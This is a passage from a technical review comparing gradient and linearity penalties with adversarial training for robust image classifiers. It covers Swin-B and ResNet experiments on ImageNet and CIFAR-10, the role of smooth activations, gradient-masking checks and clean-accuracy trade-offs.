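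Preventing a collapse can lower clean accuracy. In the GradAlign experiments at 8/255, the collapsed FGSM network had no useful robustness but was 4.2 points more accurate on clean images than the network trained with GradAlign.

Changing the attack step has produced better evidence of a clean-accuracy gain. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces FGSM's equal-sized pixel changes with a step based on a different norm. On CIFAR-10 this reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM training. With the same recipe and an ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed. The other two reached 49.34% under AutoAttack, but their clean accuracy was 75.39%, about three points lower than with the new step. Among the single-step methods in that comparison, NuAT (2021) had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, at 50.10%. It penalises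 differences between a network's scores at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy, which favours a locally constant network, a special case of a locally linear one. NuAT can still collapse at larger radii.

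## Gradient penalties on networks with smooth activations, 2024 to the present

GradAlign, ELLE and most of their successors train on attacked images. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to training on clean images alone with a gradient penalty. On ImageNet, their networks came within five points of the robust accuracy of strong adversarial training. Researchers had generally considered gradient penalties much less effective than adversarial training, and the weak results of 2020 seemed to confirm this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attributed the earlier failures mainly to the ReLU activation function, whose slope jumps at zero.

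Their training objective is the average of

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, σ = 0.225, so a change of ε in a pixel becomes a change of ε/σ, or about 0.07, in the network's input. The term (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is therefore the rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts for an FGSM attack. Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 gives the clean loss plus 1.5 times this rise. If the loss were exactly linear, that would be the same as adversarial training at 6/255, so the penalty is stronger than its nominal radius suggests.

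### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The main experiments used Swin-B, the base-sized version of a transformer that processes an image in small patches. Its activation function, GELU, is smooth. Training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and ran for 100 epochs, which took about a week on eight GPUs. For comparison, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same starting network adversarially with three PGD steps per update, using the recipe behind the best published ImageNet results at the time.

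| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a radius of 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch. At the two smaller radii, it was 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points behind. But the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps might be wider if it had been trained at a smaller radius.

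The network trained with the gradient penalty had 0.6 points higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one, but 4.5 points lower robust accuracy at 4/255. To see whether a heavier penalty would close the gap, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained it for another 30 epochs at several weights. The best robust accuracy was 52.48%, with weights of 0.6 on the loss and 1.4 on the penalty, and clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. The network was then a point less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one and still 3.6 points less robust. The researchers did not test how much clean accuracy adversarial training would recover at a slightly smaller radius.

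The time saved also depends on which form of adversarial training the penalty is compared with. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network for each update with the penalty and eight for three-step adversarial training. By the same count, two-step training would take six passes and FGSM training four. They tried FGSM training with a random start on the same transformer. At epoch 43, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalty under ten-step PGD, and then it collapsed. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalty showed no such collapse, so it was more stable than FGSM training. They did not compare the penalty with two-step training.

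On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty's lead in clean accuracy is much larger, at 7.9 points, but the adversarially trained network it was compared with performed unusually poorly. A small residual network trained with the penalty reached 77.74% on clean images and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while three-step adversarial training reached 69.81% and 42.05%. In the ELLE comparison, a small residual network trained with ten-step adversarial training reached 79.11% and 46.95%, better than the penalty on both measures. Ordinary training reached only 89.38% clean accuracy in the experiments with the penalty, so the training settings may not have suited CIFAR-10.

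### Why the activation function matters

To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with one of two smooth functions, GELU or SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the smooth versions for three epochs to recover it, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

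| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With the gradient penalty, switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points and clean accuracy by 43. With adversarial training, the same switch raised robust accuracy by one point and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. As with Swin-B, the penalty gave the smooth networks about one point more clean accuracy than adversarial training and two to three points less robust accuracy.

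A single neuron shows why ReLU makes the penalty hard to optimise. Suppose that the output is 3 · a(2x + b), where x is a pixel, a is the activation function and b is the neuron's trainable bias, and that 2x + b is currently 0.1. The slope of the output with respect to x is 6 · a′(2x + b).

With ReLU, a′ is 1 above zero and 0 below it, so the slope is 6. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the neuron off and reduce the slope to 0. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to find that change. With SiLU, the slope is 3.30 and its derivative with respect to b is 2.99. Based on that derivative, lowering b by 0.2 should reduce the slope by 0.60, and it does fall to 2.70.

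The same thing happens in deeper networks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the result for a ReLU network that reads out a score from internal features, and finds that a penalty on the score's gradient gives the biases no training signal. A penalty on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss does give them a signal, because that gradient also depends on the class probabilities, which change smoothly with the biases. But the biases can lower this penalty smoothly only by changing the probabilities, for instance by making the network more confident, which need not flatten its scores. The weights can still shrink, but that also makes it harder to tell classes apart. This would fit the ReLU network's 16.94% clean accuracy.

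Adversarial training avoids the problem because it minimises the loss itself, which has no jumps even when its slope does. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty also avoids it, because it compares the loss at two points. This may be another reason it worked so much better than the exact penalty on their ReLU networks.

In this experiment, the ReLU network could not learn with this recipe and penalty strength. A weaker penalty might have reduced its clean accuracy less, as in Finlay and Oberman's experiments, where a ReLU network trained with the exact penalty reached 87.38% on CIFAR-10. The published settings for the ResNet-50, which give the loss and the penalty equal weights of 0.5, also differ from those for the transformer.

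Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could still fail with smooth activations if the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. Among published Swin-B networks, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training, so the penalty has to reduce it about a hundredfold, and much of that reduction happens early in training.

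Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the transformer with a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which keeps a very large penalty from causing an equally large step. They started the learning rate at 0.00001, set its peak to half that of the adversarial recipe, and raised the penalty's weight gradually over the first five epochs. They suggest that earlier studies may have failed partly for lack of such precautions.

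It is less clear how smooth an activation needs to be. The slope of SiLU changes at a rate of at most 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for GELU, and SiLU did slightly better with both training methods. The differences in robust accuracy are under a point, too small to establish a pattern from one network each. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies the effect of this maximum rate directly and tests with AutoAttack.

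### What still differs from adversarial training

At the clean images, the two robust Swin-B networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Their average normalised curvature (curvature divided by gradient norm) was also nearly the same, at 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training, compared with about 10,000 after ordinary training. The penalty therefore removed most of the curvature, even though it has no curvature term.

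Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards the points that a five-step PGD attack had found. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher loss than the penalised network very close to the original images, but a lower loss further out. The penalised network's gradient norm and curvature also rose faster along the path. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalty overfits to the clean images, so the network measures well there but is less stable around them. This is a milder form of the old objection that gradient penalties constrain the loss only at the image itself.

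Nearly all the images that the adversarially trained network misclassifies before any attack have large gradients, but many of those that the penalised network misclassifies have small ones. The cross-entropy gradient is normally large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so the penalty has an especially strong effect on such images. Flattening the loss there can't improve robust accuracy, since an image that is already misclassified counts as a failure whatever the attacker does. Some of the penalty's effect may therefore be wasted, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test whether leaving out misclassified images would help.

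A third difference is that the adversarially trained network had many more gradient values close to zero, almost all in the green channel. Doubling the penalty on green to imitate this pattern slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so the pattern does not seem to explain the remaining gap.

Applying the penalty to perturbed images rather than clean ones raised robust accuracy slightly. Ten more epochs with the penalty on randomly noised images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04% and barely changed clean accuracy. For the adversarially trained network, one epoch with the penalty on attacked images raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%.

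### Aligning gradients with edges

In robust networks, the largest input gradients tend to lie along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation across pixels between the logarithm of the gradient's size and the logarithm of edge strength. The correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B network and +0.57 for both robust ones, so the ordinary network tended to be more sensitive in flat areas of the image.

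To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness or only accompanies it, they trained a network to produce the pattern. For each image, they computed an edge map by adding the squares of the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. They chose a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability, and computed the derivative of that class's score with respect to every pixel. The penalty was smallest when these derivatives pointed in the same direction as the edge map, and did not depend on their overall size.

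The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. This is about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, although the penalty uses no attacked images and does not limit the gradient's norm. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as evidence that gradients resembling the image directly cause robustness. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because training may have shortened the gradients as a side effect. The method is a worse defence than adversarial training, which was more accurate on clean images and 21 points more robust.

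Two variants failed. The first was meant to align the gradient of the loss with the edges, but the alignment never rose above zero. The second aligned only the absolute size of the score's derivatives. Training succeeded, but the network was not robust. Its derivatives were large along the edges but changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. Large gradients along the edges are evidently not enough for robustness if they vary too sharply.

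### Checks for gradient masking

Small cross-entropy gradients can make an attack fail even when the model is not robust. Under ten-step PGD, an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 0.25% of images correctly. The average gradient norm was 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.00%, which suggests that PGD had failed on those few images because of vanishing gradients.

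Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the gradient-penalised Swin-B network:

- Adding more attacks to AutoAttack, including one with a different loss, fooled the network on only another 0.08% of images.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks from 100 to 200 changed the result by 0.02%.
- The network kept 63.59% accuracy when the attack came from the adversarially trained network, but only 54% when 100-step PGD used its own gradients.
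- Its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew.

If the gradients were misleading, the transferred attack should have done relatively well. These results, together with AutoAttack's use of targeted losses and a gradient-free search, make masking an unlikely explanation for the 51.58%. But passing a checklist does not rule masking out, as Popovic and colleagues warned, and nobody appears to have designed an attack specifically against this penalty.

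### Non-robust features of other classes

A separate criticism comes from *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an input-gradient penalty suppresses non-robust features of the labelled class but leaves those of other classes in place. A feature is non-robust, in the paper's sense, if its contribution to the scores changes noticeably when the image changes slightly. For example, if a network associates a faint texture with frogs, flattening the truck score around a picture of a truck does not stop an attacker from raising the frog score by adding that texture.

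Their alternative treats each class score fᵢ(x) as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density for images and labels together. Summing over the classes gives the marginal density, a measure of how likely the image is whatever its label. The gradient of its logarithm is

Σ pᵢ · ∇fᵢ(x)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues add the norm of this average to the loss.

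The criticism applies fully to a penalty on one class's score. It applies only partly to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

∇ℓ(x) = −∇f_y(x) + Σ pᵢ · ∇fᵢ(x)

Other classes contribute here only in proportion to their probabilities. For example, a frog class with a probability of 0.001 and a score slope of 100 contributes only 0.1. An attacker could exploit the steep frog score even though it barely affects the penalty.

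The marginal-density penalty, however, gives the frog score the same small weight. The main difference is the weight on the correct class's score. When that class has a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.01 in the loss gradient and 0.99 in the marginal-density gradient. The marginal-density penalty therefore keeps flattening the correct score when the network is confident, which avoids the saturation problem of ordinary gradient penalties. Another weakness is that its terms can cancel. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5 and their scores have slopes of 100 and −100, the penalty is zero, although the loss has a slope of 100.

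Yang, Akhtar and colleagues report that their method improves resistance to attacks and makes networks less likely to attribute importance to irrelevant parts of an image, such as an empty block next to a digit. Testing their criticism would require comparing the two penalties on the same smooth network under AutoAttack, and no such comparison seems to exist. An ordinary gradient penalty already reaches 51.58% on ImageNet, so it can remove enough sensitivity to other classes to resist most attacks at 4/255, though such features may account for part of the remaining gap.

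### Newer penalties in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have independently replicated the result on ImageNet or tried the penalty on a larger network. Adversarial training improves with network size. A published adversarially trained Swin-L, which is larger than Swin-B, has 78.53% clean accuracy and 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. Newer work has mostly changed the penalty instead, and its evidence of robustness is weaker.

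*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) penalises the angle between a layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. If the gradient at an image points in the same direction as the image, a small change at right angles to the image does not alter the loss to first order. However, an attacker can choose other changes. The alignment also generalised poorly, averaging 0.94 on training images and 0.54 on test images in the first layer.

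Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on which attack is used. They do not state the perturbation radius for these results, and they attacked only images that all the networks had classified correctly.

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
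| AutoAttack, as reported | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

DeepDefense was 15 points more robust than adversarial training under APGD but almost 9 points less robust under targeted APGD. Its accuracy fell from 57.82% under the untargeted attack to 19.35% under the targeted one, which suggests that the penalty mainly made the untargeted attack less effective. The reported AutoAttack results can't be right, because AutoAttack includes a form of APGD, and an undefended network that keeps 0.12% accuracy under APGD cannot keep 86.34% under AutoAttack. The claim that DeepDefense outperforms adversarial training is therefore unproven, and the targeted APGD result is evidence against it. A related penalty based on image edges did even worse under targeted APGD, with 15.42% accuracy.

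*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) addresses the computation needed to penalise the slopes of the class scores. It uses the largest Euclidean length of any row of the Jacobian J, which is the slope of the steepest class score. If this norm is at most L everywhere within Euclidean distance ε of the input, no score can change by more than Lε, so the norm can be used directly in the margin condition from the first section. Computing every row would take one backward pass per class.

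Their method estimates the lengths from a few random vectors instead. The squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of JJᵀ. For a network with two classes, suppose that

JJᵀ = [ 9 2 ; 2 4 ]

so the rows have lengths 3 and 2. Multiplying JJᵀ by the vector (1, 1), and then multiplying each entry by the corresponding entry of that vector, gives (11, 6). The vector (1, −1) gives (7, 2). The average is (9, 4), the exact diagonal, because the other entries cancel. With more classes the cancellation is only approximate, so the method uses the estimate to pick the steepest class and then computes that row exactly.

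Tsyganov and colleagues report that image classifiers trained with their penalty generalise better than those trained with earlier Jacobian penalties. But their evidence of resistance to adversarial attacks comes from recommender systems, so it is still unproven that the penalty makes image classifiers harder to fool.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* describes a training method that uses no input derivatives. At each update, the method computes a small set of directions in which the network is especially sensitive and penalises sensitivity along them. For inputs with 784 values, the size of an MNIST image, removing just seven such directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the damage, while removing seven random directions had almost no effect. The method took less computation than three-step adversarial training.

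The directions depend on which neurons are active at the clean image, so they become unreliable when a perturbation switches many neurons on or off. Multi-step adversarial training was substantially better at large radii. The method is a promising way to save computation, but it is not yet proven as a defence because there are no AutoAttack results on larger images.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) reduce input curvature by training with a higher learning rate instead of a penalty. They measure the stability of the network's explanations but not its accuracy under attack.

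## Why clean accuracy can stay higher, and when it does not

Some networks trained with a gradient or linearity penalty have kept more clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, and others have kept less. Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the two networks differed in robustness. A fair comparison uses two networks with about the same robust accuracy on the same images under the same attack. Ideally, they also share an architecture and a training recipe.

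Whether two networks appear equally robust can depend on the attack used to test them. Qin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with only the γ part of LLR and another, with the same architecture, adversarially. Under their untargeted attack, the LLR network had 50.42% accuracy, about 3.5 points below the adversarially trained network's 53.96%. Under the stronger multi-targeted attack, the LLR network was slightly ahead, with 49.38% against 48.79%.

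### Comparisons at equal robustness

The table collects the main comparisons from the earlier sections. Each cell with two figures gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy. If one network is ahead on both, the two networks don't need equal robust accuracy for a fair comparison of clean accuracy, because giving up the leading network's extra robustness would normally only increase its lead on clean images.

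| Penalty | Data, radius and attack | Penalty | Adversarial training | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, γ only, 2 steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255, multi-targeted | 90.46%, 44.50% | 87.25%, 44.54% | In robustness, but different networks |
| LLR, γ only, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255, multi-targeted | 84.75%, 49.38% | 85.11%, 48.79% | Yes |
| LLR, both terms | CIFAR-10, 8/255, multi-targeted | 86.83%, 51.13% | 85.11%, 48.79% | Penalty ahead on both |
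| LLR, both terms, deeper network | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 86.28%, 52.84% | 85.34%, 53.42% | Nearly, but different networks |
| LLR, 2020 comparison | CIFAR-10, 0.031, multi-targeted | 91.44%, 14.58% | 83.51%, 42.11% | No |
| Gradient penalty, 2020 comparison | CIFAR-10, 0.031, multi-targeted | 80.74%, 19.15% | 83.51%, 42.11% | Penalty behind on both |
| Finite-difference penalty, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, four attacks | 90.98%, 41.31% | 83.67%, 53.98% | No |
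| LLR, both terms | ImageNet, 4/255, untargeted | 72.7%, 47.0% | 69.2%, 39.7% | Penalty ahead on both |
| LLR, both terms | ImageNet, 16/255, untargeted | 51.2%, 6.1% | 64.1%, 6.3% | In robustness, but different recipes |
| Gradient penalty, Swin-B | ImageNet, 4/255, AutoAttack | 77.78%, 51.58% | 77.20%, 56.12% | No |

The largest leads in clean accuracy, about eight points for LLR in 2020 and seven for the finite-difference penalty, come from unmatched pairs, so they are not evidence of a better trade-off.

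Two-step LLR's 3.2-point lead in clean accuracy over the equally robust published network of Mądry and colleagues may depend partly on the recipe for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a slightly wider network with four attack steps and got 87.70% clean and 45.91% robust accuracy. Two-step LLR was 2.8 points more accurate than this network on clean images and 1.4 points less robust. When the number of search steps rose from two to ten, LLR lost about 1.2 points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness it gained. At that rate, closing the robustness gap would lower LLR's clean accuracy by about 1.6 points, leaving it roughly one point ahead. This estimate is weak evidence because each network was trained only once.

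Only one pair in the table shares an architecture, activation function and learning-rate schedule and is also nearly equal in robustness. In that pair, LLR with the γ penalty alone was 0.4 points less accurate on clean images than adversarial training.

The best evidence for an advantage comes from LLR with both terms, which had higher clean and robust accuracy than the competing networks on CIFAR-10 and, by a wider margin, on ImageNet at 4/255. Both results depend on how well Qin and colleagues trained those competing networks. At 16/255, LLR's clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower than the competing network's at nearly equal robustness, although both networks failed on about 94% of the attacked images, so the similar robustness tells us little.

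### A weaker penalty

The simplest explanation for higher clean accuracy is that the penalty changes the network less than adversarial training does. If so, robustness should be lower, and the accuracy advantage should shrink as the penalty gets stronger.

The 2020 LLR network had 100% clean accuracy on its training images but was robust on only about a quarter of them, so training had hardly enforced robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made their gradient penalty heavier, their network's clean accuracy fell from slightly above that of an adversarially trained network to below it, and their network was still less robust than the adversarially trained one.

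The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can be uneven, as LLR's results with different numbers of search steps show. With the γ penalty alone, going from one step to two raised robustness by 43 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Going from two to ten raised robustness by only 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points, so each point of robustness gained meant losing about twenty times as much clean accuracy as before. A network that stops at 44% robustness avoids most of this loss, so its clean accuracy will be higher than that of one that reaches 50%.

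Adversarial training can also keep more clean accuracy, in exchange for less robustness, by using a smaller radius. This is how Finlay and Oberman's network, adversarially trained at 2/255, achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than the one trained with their finite-difference penalty. Comparing two-step LLR with adversarial training at a smaller radius would be a good test of LLR, but no one appears to have published that comparison under the multi-targeted attack.

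However, a weaker penalty cannot explain every result. The gradient-penalised network of 2020 was less than half as robust as the adversarially trained one, yet it lost more clean accuracy. Adding the slope term to LLR made the penalty stronger and improved both clean and robust accuracy. The methods must therefore differ in how much clean accuracy they lose for the same robustness, as well as in how much robustness they are designed to achieve.

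### The clean loss in the objective

LLR and gradient penalties add terms to the loss on clean images, while standard adversarial training uses only attacked images. Perhaps these methods keep more clean accuracy because they train on clean images directly. If so, adding the clean loss to adversarial training should recover some clean accuracy without much loss of robustness.

Yang and colleagues tested this with the version of robust self-training that uses only labelled images. It minimises the average of

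ℓ(x) + β · ℓ(x′)

where x′ is the attacked image and β is the weight on its loss. Write R for the rise in loss that the attack causes, so that ℓ(x′) = ℓ(x) + R. The objective then becomes

(1 + β) · ℓ(x) + β · R

while adversarial training minimises ℓ(x) + R. Adversarial training therefore already includes the clean loss. What self-training changes is the weight on the rise relative to the clean loss, which drops from 1 to β/(1 + β). The results on CIFAR-10 follow this relative weight closely:

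| Training | Relative weight on the rise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 85.11% | 38.17% |
| Self-training, β = 1 | 0.50 | 84.61% | 39.29% |
| Self-training, β = 2 | 0.67 | 83.87% | 40.06% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 83.51% | 42.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest gain in clean accuracy is 1.6 points, with a loss of 3.9 points in robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, self-training with β = 0.5 gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.4 points of robustness. A weaker penalty would produce the same kind of trade-off. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also slightly uneven, because Yang and colleagues started self-training at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other methods.

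The same calculation shows that LLR does not favour the clean loss. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 2, the linearity measure γ a weight of 4 and the slope term a weight of 3. Dividing by 2 gives

ℓ(x) + 2γ + 1.5 · | δ_LLRᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

At δ_LLR, the loss rises by at most γ plus the slope term. LLR therefore penalises this rise, relative to the clean loss, at least 1.5 times as heavily as adversarial training would at the same point. The gradient penalty on the Swin-B network also gives the predicted rise 1.5 times the weight of the clean loss. So keeping ℓ(x) as a separate term does not by itself explain higher clean accuracy.

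TRADES provides better evidence that the form of the objective matters. In the 2020 comparison, TRADES with β = 1 was about as robust as adversarial training and 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. With β = 3, it was more accurate than adversarial training by 2.0 points on clean images and 2.4 points under attack. One possible reason is that TRADES requires only that the network make the same prediction on the clean and attacked images, while adversarial training requires the correct label on the attacked image. The first requirement is easier to meet when the network cannot yet classify the image.

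### Overfitting to attacked images

Adversarial training may also lose clean accuracy because it generalises poorly from the training images. Poor generalisation in accuracy under attack is a separate problem from poor generalisation in clean accuracy.

In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise while accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall, usually soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. Rice and co-authors reported this in 2020 and tried several standard remedies for overfitting, but none did better than stopping training early, according to *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022). Researchers later reduced the problem by smoothing the labels and weights or by adding more varied training images.

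Early stopping makes adversarial training a stronger baseline for comparison with LLR. The early-stopped network in the table above has 85.34% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 85.27% of the deeper softplus network that Qin and colleagues trained adversarially. The early-stopped network's robust accuracy is 53.42% under AutoAttack, while the older network had 49.79% under the multi-targeted attack. The networks have different architectures, so early stopping may not account for the whole difference, but much of LLR's original lead disappears against the early-stopped network.

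Raghunathan and co-authors studied how adversarial training affects clean error, using a synthetic regression problem on which Yang and colleagues later tested LLR. The function to learn is a staircase, so a predictor that is both accurate and robust exists. Adversarial training also fits shifted copies of each example, which forces the learned curve to be level around every training point. With few points, this can badly distort the curve between them, but with plenty of data the extra clean error almost vanishes.

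If overfitting is responsible, a general remedy for overfitting should raise the clean accuracy of adversarial training at equal robustness. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and hardly changed robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, which went from 43.51% to 43.07%. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and accuracy under the multi-targeted attack by 3.2 points. TRADES with β = 3 and dropout reached 86.43% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.01% under PGD, 2.9 and 5.5 points more than adversarial training without dropout. At least part of the usual loss in clean accuracy can therefore be avoided without a gradient or linearity penalty.

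Li and Spratling's analysis suggests how such penalties might help. Adversarial training works partly as a hidden gradient penalty, and they argue that the strength of this effect depends on how good the attack is. They measure the training attack's effectiveness by dividing the rise in loss it causes by the rise that 50-step PGD causes. If the training attack raises the loss by 0.6 and 50-step PGD raises it by 0.8, the effectiveness is 0.75.

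As training continues, the loss becomes more curved and the training attack less effective. The hidden penalty weakens, the gradients grow and overfitting gets worse. Li and Spratling reduced robust overfitting by penalising the loss gradients and, separately, by subtracting the clean loss from the adversarial loss. That subtraction helped is more evidence against the idea that robust methods work well because they put extra weight on the clean loss. Their own method penalises the difference between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. They combine it with adversarial training, so their results support using the two together but provide little evidence about whether a penalty can replace attacks.

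A penalty does not guarantee good generalisation. The gradient-penalised network of 2020 had a clean accuracy 14.2 points lower on test images than on training images, nearly as large a gap as adversarial training's 16.3 points.

### Margins larger than necessary

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by pushing the boundary between classes further from the training images than robustness requires. They called this extra distance excessive margin.

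Training could favour a more distant boundary even when an image is already safe from the attack. Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their scores shrinks by 0.5 for every unit that an attacker moves the pixels towards the boundary. The attacker can move them by up to 8 units. If the boundary is 10 units away, the gap after the attack is 1 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.31. If the boundary is 16 units away, the gap is 4 and the loss is 0.02. The image is safe in both cases, but the loss is lower when the boundary is further away.

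A distant boundary lowers clean accuracy only if it puts images of another class on the wrong side. In principle there is plenty of room to avoid this, because the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 54 units apart, and a boundary halfway between them would be about 27 units from each. The explanation therefore also assumes that real networks can't place their boundaries so precisely. This is plausible, because changing the weights to move the boundary around one image also moves it around others.

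If excessive margins explain why penalised networks have higher clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, then penalised networks should have smaller margins at equal robustness, at least on images that are already safe. This could happen because the cross-entropy gradient becomes very small when the network is confident, so a penalty on that gradient may stop moving the boundary earlier than a loss measured after an attack. No one appears to have tested this by comparing the margins of equally robust networks.

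The closest evidence comes from Finlay and Oberman's ℓ2 experiments, where the penalised network had a larger average distance to an adversarial example than the adversarially trained one, but its clean accuracy was four points lower. This fits the idea that larger margins reduce clean accuracy, although here the larger margin came from the penalty rather than from adversarial training.

Recent theory suggests that this cost depends on the size of the network. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, define a classifier's class stability as the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. They consider problems with some unavoidable error, such as noisy labels. If a classifier with p parameters nevertheless fits n training images of d values each almost perfectly, its stability is, with high probability, at most about

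constant × √( p / (n · d) )

as long as this term is the larger of the two in their bound. Quadrupling the number of parameters then doubles the limit. For a network to fit the data and also be highly stable, p has to be of the order of n · d, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This is only a rough guide, because the constant is unknown and the dimension that matters may be much smaller than the number of pixel values.

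In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were more stable and had higher test accuracy. A large enough network can therefore have both large margins and high clean accuracy. The bound applies to any training method, so it gives penalties no particular advantage over adversarial training.

### Against better adversarial training

Most of the adversarially trained networks in the first table are several years old. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was Wide-ResNet-94-16, a very large residual network trained with 300 million synthetic images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, making it more accurate on clean images and far more robust than either two-step LLR or the 2020 LLR network. Its clean accuracy almost matches the 93.81% that Yang and colleagues got from ordinary training on a smaller network.

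The second network in the ranking, a modified version of the leader, has 93.60% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. According to *RobustBench*, the benchmark's organisers invite such attacks so that new defences do not simply adapt to AutoAttack.

More data and larger networks may eventually stop helping. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with both but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is much further from that limit. The leading CIFAR-100 network in RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, trained with 50 million synthetic images, had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66%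 robust accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues collected published ImageNet networks that show how the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training varies with architecture and size. Apart from the older ResNet-50, the networks' results were among the best available in 2024. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Architecture | Ordinary, clean | Adversarial, clean | Clean accuracy lost | Adversarial, robust |
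|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.35% | 63.99% | 12.4 points | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | 84.84% | 76.86% | 8.0 points | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 86.13% | 78.53% | 7.6 points | 59.56% |

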